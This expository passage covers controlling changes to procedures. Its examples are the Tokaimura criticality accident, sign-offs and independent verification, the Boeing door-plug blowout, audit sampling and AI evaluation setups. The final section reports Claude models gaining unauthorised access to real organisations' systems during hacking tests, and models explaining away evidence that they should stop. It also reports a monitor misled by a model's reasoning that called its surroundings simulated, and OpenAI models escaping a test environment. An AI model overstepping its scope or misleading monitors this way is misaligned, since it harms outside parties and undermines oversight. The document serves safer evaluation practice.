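| 1993 | Workers dissolve purified uranium in steel buckets instead of the licensed vessel, then mix the batches in narrow columns | 2.4 kg per bucket; shape of the columns | JCO's safety group |
| 1996 | They use buckets for impure uranium too | The same | JCO's safety group |
| 1999 | They mix the batches in a wide precipitation tank instead of the columns | Only the 2.4 kg limit | Oral, without consulting safety staff |

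Each change made the work easier. Kobayashi and Tamura explain that the licensed vessel was awkward for dividing the product into small containers. Mixing in the columns was slow, and filling the final containers from them was hard work. The precipitation tank had a mechanical stirrer and was more convenient.

The last change could not work safely. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the Japanese government's inquiry, describes one lot for mixing as about 40 litres containing 14.5 kg of uranium. Workers used the tank to mix several batches together, but its limit allowed only one. Anyone who compared the purpose of the change with the limit would have seen the conflict.

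The crew poured in four batches on 29 September and three more the next morning. As the seventh went in, at about 10:35, a worker saw a blue flash. The tank then held about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. Water in the tank's cooling jacket reflected neutrons back into the solution and helped keep the reaction going. The authorities evacuated 161 nearby residents and advised about 310,000 other people to stay indoors.

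Lack of training made the change more dangerous. According to Clefs CEA, the workers were used to less enriched uranium, for which the limit was 16 kg, and did not know the risk. According to Kobayashi and Tamura, the person who allowed the change had also misunderstood the concentration of the solution.

#### Where the accounts differ

The sources differ on when the buckets were introduced. The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) dates the modified procedure to November 1996 and does not mention 1993. The IAEA team visited only two weeks after the accident and warned that much of its information would be revised. The November 1996 date matches the second change in the French account, so the team may have been told only about the most recent version of the manual.

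The accounts also differ on who approved the changes. An early report in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, named a production manager and a managing director, while Clefs CEA says the company's safety group approved the first two changes. The Nuclear Safety Commission criticised JCO for not requiring its safety management chief or its chief nuclear fuel technician to approve staff revisions to manuals. These statements can all be true, because JCO's rules made consulting safety staff optional. The safety group could have approved the earlier changes even though no one was required to ask it.

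In 1999 the supervisor raised the question with a production engineer, who judged that consultation was unnecessary, and none took place. JCO had written its first two departures into its own manual. The IAEA found that even this revised procedure did not mention mixing in the precipitation tank, so the workers also departed from the manual on the day of the accident.

According to all these accounts, JCO did not get the government's permission for the changes. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company knew the regulators would refuse. That is plausible, but the magazine published the claim soon after the accident and gave no source for it.

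#### Approval by the wrong body

JCO's managers had the authority to change the company's manual but not the conditions of its licence. They may have followed the company's rules when they approved the first two changes, but their approval could not authorise the work. A worker on the floor would have taken a manual with the right signatures as permission to do it.

The internal approval probably made the last step easier. Once buckets were in the manual, pouring their contents into another vessel was only a small departure from normal practice, though a large one from the licensed process. The test of intent would have stopped the 1999 change, because the narrow columns were a safety measure. It should also have raised doubts in 1993, when JCO replaced a vessel that was safe because of its shape with buckets that workers had to fill correctly.

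Asking the government might not have been enough. The Nuclear Safety Commission found that the original safety review had concentrated on equipment and may not have covered the dissolving step adequately. It also found that regulators had no valid checks on whether the company followed the rules. Labour inspectors visited once a year, according to the trade magazine, and found the building closed in each of the two years before the accident. Changes have to be referred to the right body, but that body also has to look at how people do the work.

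### When the official route is too slow

A demanding approval process can lead to the unauthorised changes it is meant to prevent. Bourrier's comparison of nuclear plants suggested that workers who cannot get a change approved quickly may make it themselves without telling anyone. Tokaimura is weaker evidence for this objection. JCO found the licensed production method slow, rather than the approval process, and if its managers did expect the regulator to refuse a change, faster approval would not have removed their reason for not asking.

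The most direct remedy is to have reviewers on shift. If an engineer and a procedure writer are on duty at night, the crew with the broken gauge may get an answer before handover. This costs money, and the reviewers may come to share the crew's worries about the schedule. On the San Onofre permit, the first two signers both worked in operations, so they could judge whether the change was practical but might not have known why an engineer had chosen a limit. A plant can reduce this weakness by keeping an engineer on call and listing the subjects on which the signers must phone the engineer.

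Plants can also sort changes into tiers, so that a new valve number does not wait in the same queue as a new pressure limit. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), ties the degree of control to whether a procedural change is minor or major. The sorting is the weak point, because the person who does it is often the one in a hurry. A fixed list of changes that can never be minor helps: anything that affects a limit, a waiting time, a hold point, an independent check, a material, or the order of steps that isolate a hazard. Under such a list, two of the three proposals for OP-114 could not be classed as minor, whatever the intent behind them.

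Finally, reviewers need deadlines. The fourteen-day limit applies after the work is done, so it does not help a crew that is waiting to start. When a job has stopped, a plant could promise a first answer within an hour and pass the request to a more senior person if the hour runs out. Silence must never count as approval, because requests would then get the least review on the busiest nights. Nor should a question lapse, as the query about British Rail's testing instruction did before the Clapham Junction accident.

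Review deadlines create their own risk, because a reviewer with ten minutes left may approve a change without reading it or refuse it without thinking. But a quick refusal is still useful if it gives a reason. A supervisor who learns at 2 a.m. that the limit will stay at 0.2 bar can move the mechanics to another job and have someone look for the leak.

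## Signing off the work and auditing for lost checks

Once the crew has an approved change, the supervisor still needs to know that someone did the work as changed, and often the only evidence is a column of initials.

### What a signature should attest

Initials on OP-114, the invented pump procedure, could stand for any of these statements:

- I did this step.
- I watched someone else do it.
- I went to the equipment afterwards and checked its condition.
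- I read the record and found it complete.

If the signer has seen only the paperwork, the signature adds nothing to what the supervisor knows about the pump. At N-Prime, the inspector stamped for a hardware check he had not made. When a column is headed "Initials", the reader has to guess what the signer meant to confirm. A procedure writer can reduce the ambiguity by printing the statement beside the box, for example "I read PG-5 after the ten-minute wait".

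The signer needs first-hand knowledge of the step and enough training to judge it. At a hold point, the signer also needs authority. An experienced mechanic may understand the isolation of pump P-2, but only the shift supervisor can release the pump at step 7.

People should sign for each step after finishing it and before starting the next. If an operator forgets, an honest late entry gives both the time of the work and the time of writing. It is better still to check the condition again, if possible, and sign for the new check. Nobody can check a ten-minute wait afterwards, so if no one noted when it began, the crew has to repeat it.

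Requiring a signature can put people off using a form. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* describes a hospital that deliberately left space for a signature or date off its checklist. Staff feared that if they signed and someone later found a mistake, they would be held accountable for the harm. In contrast, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2021), in *How Much and What Local Adaptation Is Acceptable?*, found that 23 of 24 Swiss surgical checklists required at least one signature. A team may accept an unsigned checklist more easily, but an auditor cannot tell from it who took part.

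### Independent verification

The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) is based on the idea that any operator can make a mistake but two are unlikely to make the same one independently. Suppose an operator leaves a valve open once in 200 isolations, and a second operator overlooks an open valve once in 50 checks. If the checks are independent, an open valve gets past both people once in 10,000 isolations. If the second operator skips the check half the time and relies on the first one's initials, it happens about once in 390, but the completed forms look the same.

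The guide recommends separating the two people by time and distance. A verifier who watches a colleague read the step, find the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that the colleague chose the right valve. Someone who arrives later and reads the procedure and label for themselves is more likely to notice a mistake.

Some work doesn't allow this separation. A verifier may have to watch someone set a partly open valve, because its position is hard to judge afterwards. Fitting a temporary wire in the wrong place could shut down important equipment at once, so a later check couldn't prevent it. In these cases the guide recommends "concurrent dual verification". Two people identify the component independently and agree on the action, then one watches the other perform it.

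The guide lets a plant exempt a component from verification if its position does not affect how the system performs, or if an operator would know immediately that the position was wrong. It also allows an exemption if checking the component would significantly expose the verifier to radiation or hazardous material, but the plant should then find another way to check, such as a reliable remote reading. The operations supervisor should approve each exemption. Position lights alone do not justify an exemption, because a valve can be partly open while its "open" light is off, as happened at the Columbia plant.

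Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how second checks work in practice, because nurses often have to double-check medicines. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

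*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a more favourable result, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, although the double-checked prescriptions may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not defined or measured whether the second check was independent. The hospital evidence therefore shows little about how well a truly independent check works, but it suggests that a rule requiring one rarely produces it.

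### Hold points, "not applicable" and late signatures

A written hold point stops only people who read it. The mechanics could open the casing of P-2 while the crew is still on step 5, unless the supervisor withholds something they need, such as their work permit. A supervisor can also weaken a hold point by signing it at the start of the shift to save time, or by releasing the pump over the telephone on the operator's word.

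"N/A" is easy to misuse because it makes the form look complete even if the supervisor never agreed to it. If crews mark a step N/A on half of all jobs, the procedure probably covers two types of job, and its owner should split it.

Each of these controls can fail in a way that leaves traces in the record:

| Control | How it fails | What an auditor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | The operator initials the whole column at the end | Electronic entries a few seconds apart, or the same reading on every copy for a year |
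| Independent verification | The second operator copies the first | Both sets of initials within a minute, although the breaker is a long walk away |
| Hold point | Work starts before the release | A start time on the mechanics' job card that is earlier than the supervisor's signature |
| Not applicable | The crew uses it to skip an inconvenient step | The same step marked N/A on one shift only, with no reason |
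| Late signature | Someone fills in the blanks before filing the form | Initials dated on a day when the signer was not at work |

Most of these clues can have an innocent explanation. A gauge may really read 0.1 bar every month. A form filled in honestly can also look worse than a false one, because it contains late entries, corrections and occasional disagreements between the two operators. Managers who reward tidy forms may encourage crews to hide problems.

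### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, found that four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months earlier. Without them, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over many flights until it came free.

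The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the bolts in place. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. The fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to replace them, but only Boeing's staff could open the plug to give access. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance of the plug, listed the steps for refitting it, and required a quality inspector's final sign-off.

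Some people at the factory knew about this rule. On 17 September, someone wrote in the log staff used to track the repair that "a removal needs to [be] written first". According to another entry the next morning, the door manager said a mechanic was opening the door. The member of the 24-person door team who usually opened plugs was on leave. Nobody created a removal record. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when none of the door team was on duty, and investigators never learned who had opened or closed it.

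A photograph that Boeing staff exchanged that evening shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. By the next day, interior panels covered it. A quality inspector then gave the final sign-off for the inspection that had found the rivets. She told investigators she had confirmed that the rivet steps were signed off but had not looked at the aircraft. The computer system would not accept a final sign-off while a linked repair was open, but it had no entry for the plug.

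An earlier false entry on the same job was caught the same day. On 6 September, a contractor working for Spirit stamped the five rivets as replaced, but a Boeing inspector recorded that someone had only painted over them. According to Spirit, the contractor had confused the aircraft with another one. The inspector caught the mistake by checking the rivets rather than the stamp.

The plug was opened outside the controlled record, so there was no changed step, blank box or overdue approval for a reviewer to find. A marked-up procedure would have left something on the page to question. Without a record, nothing prompted anyone to check that the bolts were back. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called this reliance on "a single point of failure", according to Michigan Public's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* (2025).

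There was perhaps one other chance to notice the missing bolts. On 1 September, staff had signed every step of the original inspection except the last. They should instead have marked the steps that would need repeating near the plug after the rivet work. None of those steps mentioned the bolts. The NTSB concluded only that a second look at the area, which would have included a search for open holes, might have shown that the bolts were missing.

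Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. The company had revised it 11 times in ten years. The NTSB thought that workers who struggled with it might wrongly decide they did not need a record. That explanation is reasonable, but investigators could not identify the person who opened the plug, so they could not establish what that person knew.

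To make a repeat less likely, Boeing has since revised the instruction and now lets only people who have completed extra training start a removal record. The restriction may produce better records, but it could also leave an evening shift with nobody able to create one. Boeing and Spirit have also designed two extra retaining devices for the plug. Fitters cannot install the interior panel unless the devices are engaged, and tethers keep removed bolts hanging in view. The design therefore acts as a physical hold point even if nobody creates a removal record. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting it in 2026, once it was certified.

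### Auditing for lost checks

An auditor who starts from completed forms cannot find work that produced no form. In January 2024, a review of Boeing's records found 62 documented cases since 2018 in which staff had opened or removed a door plug. Every case had its removal record, but the review could only find openings that someone had documented. Inspections of the aircraft themselves were better evidence. They covered nearly all of the 171 aircraft under the regulator's order, and the bolts were in place on every aircraft inspected.

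Some audit checks should therefore start from the equipment or from informal traces of work. An auditor at Renton could have searched the repair log for words such as "open" and "removal", then asked for the matching records. The NTSB's investigators also used emails, text messages, timecards and badge logs to reconstruct events. These sources have gaps. For example, Boeing staff did not usually badge into their normal work area, so a missing entry did not prove someone was absent.

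Where completed forms exist, the auditor can compare each one with the revision in force on the day of the job. Every difference, such as "two minutes" written over "ten minutes" on a copy of OP-114, needs an approval timed before the work. The auditor also looks for blank boxes, N/A entries and the traces listed above. The comparison won't catch an operator who waits two minutes but leaves the printed text alone, so auditors also need to watch some jobs.

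Dividing the number of mark-ups on each procedure by the number of times it was used shows which documents give crews the most trouble. Twelve mark-ups in 300 uses is a rate of 4%, while six in eight uses is 75%, and the second procedure needs rewriting. A count of zero may mean that the document fits the job well or that the crew has stopped writing its changes down. If one shift marks up a tenth of its copies and another never does, the auditor should visit the second shift too.

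The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees Boeing's factories, had no count of this kind. In the year to September 2023 it completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged breaches. None cited the removal instruction, although it had featured in 16 compliance cases since 2018. The audit records grouped findings under headings such as "manufacturing process control", and totals for such headings do not show repeated problems with a single instruction.

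Boeing's internal audits repeatedly found unauthorised removals. The company responded with revisions, training and reminders to staff, but the problem continued. An audit therefore has to count unauthorised removals and also check whether the last correction worked.

The auditor needs a list of temporary changes that gives each one's approval date, deadline for full review and expiry date. Suppose a crew got approval on 3 March to read a test gauge in place of PG-5, with 14 days for the review. If the reviewers signed on 2 April, they were 16 days late, and the auditor should find out how many crews used the change in the meantime. Repeated renewals also matter, because a plant that renews a 45-day change three times has used it for six months without issuing a revision.

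The last test compares the current version with the first one. The table gives an invented history for OP-114.

| Check | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to start P-2 after locking its breaker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pressure limit | 0.5 bar | 0.5 bar | 0.5 bar | 0.2 bar |
| Wait before the final reading | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
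| Second operator's check | Breaker only | Breaker and valves | Breaker and valves | Breaker and valves |

A reviewer who compares Revision 4 only with Revision 3 sees just a stricter pressure limit. Comparing it with the earlier revisions as well shows that Revision 3 removed an attempted start. That check proved that the operator had opened the right breaker. Without it, the second operator might not notice a mistake if the breaker's label is wrong. The writer of Revision 3 may have had a good reason to remove the check, such as a risk that a start signal could damage the pump. If the supporting document gives no reason, the procedure's owner should either restore the check or justify leaving it out.

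### How hospitals changed the surgical checklist

Researchers have made this kind of comparison with the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist, which a surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Solsky and colleagues' *World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist Modification* (2020) compared 155 hospital checklists, collected through online searches and direct requests, with the original.

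Hospitals had modified all 155 checklists. The median checklist had lost five of the WHO's 28 items, or about 18%, and gained 13 new ones. (Fridrich and colleagues count 22 items in the same WHO list, so the percentage depends partly on how the list is divided.) The most commonly removed item, missing from 75% of the checklists, was the check that a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. Four items from the section on anticipated critical events, in which the team shares its concerns about the operation, were each missing from 39% to 48% of the checklists.

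The Swiss checklists had a similar gap. The WHO list contains ten prompts for conversation, but the median Swiss checklist had four, and only a quarter asked team members to introduce themselves. According to Fridrich and colleagues, the WHO's guide says hospitals should never remove these prompts. The Swiss hospitals kept or added items that one person can verify and tick, and dropped many that require people to talk to each other.

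The hospitals did not break a rule by adapting the checklist. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* quotes WHO guidelines that say "additions and modifications to fit local practice are encouraged". China's health ministry expanded its official version from 22 items to 33. At the Ethiopian hospital, staff did the first stage in a small side room before attaching the patient to any monitors, so they moved the equipment checks to the second stage. If those checks had stayed in the first stage, staff might have ticked them before anyone could test the equipment.

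Hospitals have other good reasons to adapt checklists. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* found through interviews that small Canadian hospitals tended to remove items for operations they did not perform. Hospitals also learn from their own accidents. A Canadian surgeon quoted in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* said that two or three operations on the wrong side of the body led to an urgent review of the list. Staff may also be more willing to use a checklist they helped to shape.

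The objection is that a change made for convenience can be mistaken for one that meets a local need. The small Canadian hospitals also tended to waive team introductions, presumably because people there know each other, but a temporary nurse may not know the team. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* describes a university hospital in Basel that kept only the two stages it considered most important. Both take place after the patient is under anaesthetic and can no longer correct a mistake about their identity or the side of the operation. The hospital may well have checked these details elsewhere. Fridrich and colleagues suspect that many adaptations rest on personal assumptions and are made without advice from a checklist specialist. They would still let hospitals adapt the list, but want better guidance on how to do it.

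Both comparisons looked at documents rather than operations. A team may check the pulse oximeter by habit after the checklist drops it, or skip an item that is still printed. The 155 checklists were not a random sample, and neither comparison measured whether patients were harmed after a hospital removed an item. The results show which checks tend to disappear, so a hospital can use them to decide which removals need a written reason.

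### What a clean sample proves

Auditors usually examine a sample of completed procedures because they don't have time to read them all. Suppose 5% of a plant's completed copies have an unauthorised change. If an auditor picks 20 copies at random, the chance that none of them has such a change is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one changed copy, the auditor needs a sample large enough that the chance of missing them all is 5% or less. For a sample of *n* copies, this means 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, which is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 copies. The same calculation works for other rates:

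| Copies with an unauthorised change | Chance that a sample of 20 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

The same calculation can be used in reverse to find how high the true rate could be when a sample is clean. If an auditor finds nothing in 20 random copies, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate about one such sample in 20 would be clean. A clean sample of 59 lowers the limit to about 5%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of the limit. An audit report that states this limit is more useful than one that only reports "no findings".

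These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every unauthorised change. If the auditor spots only half, a true rate of 5% is effectively 2.5%. The auditor then finds nothing in 60% of 20-copy samples, and needs to check 119 copies instead of 59.

The auditor must also pick the copies at random from all the work. If only the night shift makes unauthorised changes and the auditor picks 20 copies from the day shift, the audit will find none of them. Sampling each shift and each type of job separately prevents this. A random sample is slightly less likely to miss the changes when the set of records is small. If three of 60 copies contain a change, a random sample of 20 misses all three about 29% of the time.

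For a dangerous job that crews do once a month, the auditor can avoid the problem by reading all 12 copies from the past year.

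## Controlling the procedure for an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers run many of them before releasing a model. The result is usually a score, which, like a column of initials, means little to someone who does not know what the testers did. Most of the procedure is software and settings. Changing one line in a configuration file can matter as much as shortening a wait in OP-114, the invented pump procedure, but someone who sees only the score has no crossed-out text to alert them to the change.

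### How an evaluation runs

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests how well its models can hack into computers before release, so that it can design suitable safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began these tests in February 2025 with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges. In such a challenge, the model has to break into another machine on a private network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. A test of this kind goes roughly like this:

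1. Testers choose a checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training, and decide which safeguards to switch off.
2. The evaluation harness, the software through which they test the model, starts a sandbox. This is an isolated computing environment that contains the target machine.
3. The harness sends the model a prompt that describes the task and the tools available, such as a command line.
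4. The model replies with a command. The harness runs it in the sandbox and returns the output. This repeats until the model finds the flag, gives up or reaches a limit.
5. A grader, which can be a simple program or another AI model, marks the run as a pass or a fail.
6. Testers repeat the run, because the same model can act differently each time, and compare the success rate with a threshold.

Anthropic switches off its usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the underlying model can do. Outside firms build some of the challenges and help run them, which makes the tests more varied but gives those firms control over part of the procedure.

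### What to fix and record

Nine items need a recorded value before anyone can interpret the score. The examples in the table are invented.

| Item | What to record | How an unrecorded change could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Exact identifier and active safeguards | Testers evaluate Monday's checkpoint and the company releases Friday's |
| Task set | Version and any tasks removed | A model solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. Someone drops five broken tasks that it failed, and the score becomes 67% |
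| Prompt | Full text | One model gets a hint that the others did not |
| Harness | Code version and what it carries over between steps | A better harness looks like a better model |
| Tools | List and versions | A model fails because its debugger does not start |
| Network access | Permitted connections and the result of a test | The model finds the answer online |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning effort, randomness, limits, number of attempts | A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts passes 89% of tasks if testers count the best of ten |
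| Grader | Version, instructions and what it can see | A lenient grader accepts partial answers |
| Pass threshold | The number and the date someone set it | Staff choose the limit after they see the score |

The number of runs also affects how much results can differ by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% and testers make 50 runs, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A second batch of 50 could easily score 10 points higher or lower than the first, even if the procedure hasn't changed.

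A model's name does not identify which checkpoint was tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test for biased reasoning, meaning that a model explains away evidence that it should stop. The testers ran 12 scenarios five times each, and a grader scored every run from 1 (best) to 10. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4, while one from late in training averaged about 1.7. A report that gave only the first figure for "Opus 5" would be out of date by the end of training.

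The material a grader sees may matter as much as its instructions. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI model that looks for reckless behaviour, over a transcript from Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when engineers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results. Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. A grader that reads the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

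The case for setting a threshold beforehand comes from the same model. Anthropic trained two candidates for Mythos 5, one with extra training tasks that taught it to respect limits and one without. The candidate without those tasks did slightly worse on tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, but the gap was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Employees found that candidate easier to use, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. Deciding beforehand how large a drop was acceptable, and how many runs it would take to detect one, would have made the result harder to set aside, although a real but small drop might still have passed.

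### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Most of the difference came from the harness. The figures below are from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

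| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | Not given |

A game takes many moves, and the harness sends the model a series of requests. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long for the model to process. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that the model solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

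The two best-known scores also differ in reasoning effort, while a strict comparison would change only the harness. The bottom row suggests that a strict comparison would support the same conclusion, because the model scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored poorly on the games. Its scores tripled when they retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. The argument is reasonable if customers will use the model with those features. However, if every developer uses its own adapter, a league table measures the adapters as well as the models. *GPT-6 Astra scores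 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral, which makes it better for comparing companies. For a test of dangerous abilities, the more capable harness is usually safer, because a weak one might not show what the model will be able to do in customers' software.

Either score is misleading without the name of its harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW published the mismatched comparison and later acknowledged doing so.

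A published result also needs revision control, so readers can tell whether the model or the method has changed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives its time-horizon estimates version numbers such as TH1.1. These estimates express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Anthropic adds dated notes to its reports when it corrects a detail. Both practices let readers match a quoted figure to its version, as a revision number does on a printed procedure.

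### The internet connection nobody had checked

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its hacking tests had run on machines connected to the internet, although the prompt described the environment as a simulation in which the model had no internet access. In a few runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic ran these tests in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached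 the internet.

Anthropic describes the incident as a misconfiguration, and no published evidence shows that anyone knowingly altered an approved setup. Both companies assumed that the network was closed without verifying it, much as the crew at Sunnyvale assumed that the N-Prime cart was ready. At xAI, by contrast, someone changed a live product's prompt without approval.

An auditor who checked the prompt against its approved text would not have found the fault, because the approved text contained the same untested statement. The prompt also addressed that statement to the model, the only participant that could not close the connection.

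Faults of this kind also make the test less accurate. In three of the four incidents that Anthropic eventually found, the model had trouble reaching its intended target. If a target is offline, a developer can't judge the model's skill from a failed run, and will underestimate it by counting the run as a failure.

#### The fourth incident

The July review missed a case because Anthropic searched only the runs in which it believed internet access was possible, and its belief about which environments were closed had just proved wrong. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found another set of runs that had been connected to the internet. One of these, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The false condition had therefore been in use, at least at times, for about six months.

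Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. This time it first looked in the transcripts for traces such as public internet addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in that first stage. Anthropic reports that it found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search was a much better audit than the July review because it did not depend on anyone knowing which sandboxes were connected.

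Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. By September it thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and too willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still names the configuration error as the proximate cause and believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

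#### METR's review

METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. It released a report on Anthropic's research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes that report as separate from the investigation.

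In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. A review based only on a report can find weak arguments in it, but cannot establish whether a sandbox was closed. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has since begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

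### The remedies

Anthropic had put a large effort into securing its own systems that spring, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. The incidents showed that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Automated monitors then found sandbox misconfigurations in its internal evaluations too. Models had used some of them, but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox.

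The company paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices, which it also follows itself:

- Allow no connection out of the sandbox except to the model, and verify this before every evaluation begins.
- Before any runs, have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet access. It must stop and report if it succeeds.
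- Confirm that each challenge is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another one.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
- Monitor each run continuously, and end it if the model goes beyond the scope.

The published practices do not specify who should verify the network or what record to keep. If Irregular fills in a form and Anthropic reads it, the two companies could repeat the original mistake despite having better records. The invented checklist below, EV-12, combines the practices with the controlled items and adds an independent check.

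| Step | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the checkpoint, task set, prompt, harness, tools, settings and grader with the approved test plan. | Versions and initials |
| 2 | From every machine in the sandbox, try to reach a test server outside it. Every attempt must fail. | Results and time |
| 3 | Open the connection on a spare machine and repeat the attempt. It must succeed. Delete the spare machine. | Result |
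| 4 | Run the known solution to each task. Every task must be solvable. | List of failures |
| 5 | A second person, who did not build the sandbox, repeats step 2. | Results and initials |
| 6 | HOLD. Do not start until the evaluation lead has checked steps 1 to 5. | Lead's signature |
| 7 | Run the evaluation with live monitoring. | Transcripts and alerts |
| 8 | Compare the score with the threshold in the test plan. | Score and decision |

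Step 3 is included because a broken test script gives the same result as a closed network. Even with that step, the check could miss a route. In one of the incidents, the model reached the internet with credentials it had found inside the environment, so a test without those credentials might have missed the route. Blocking and recording all traffic at the sandbox's outer boundary covers routes that nobody thought to test.

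Testers also make changes partway through an evaluation. Suppose the harness keeps timing out, and after 20 of 50 tasks an engineer raises the limit from 10 minutes to 30. The final score then combines results from two procedures. The engineer can record the change, get it approved and repeat the first 20 tasks, or report the two groups of results separately. If someone rebuilds the sandbox after a crash, the team has to repeat steps 2 to 6, because the earlier checks applied to machines that no longer exist.

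#### Instructions in place of assurances

Anthropic wants testers to write the network limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and the model may take whatever it finds online to be part of the exercise.

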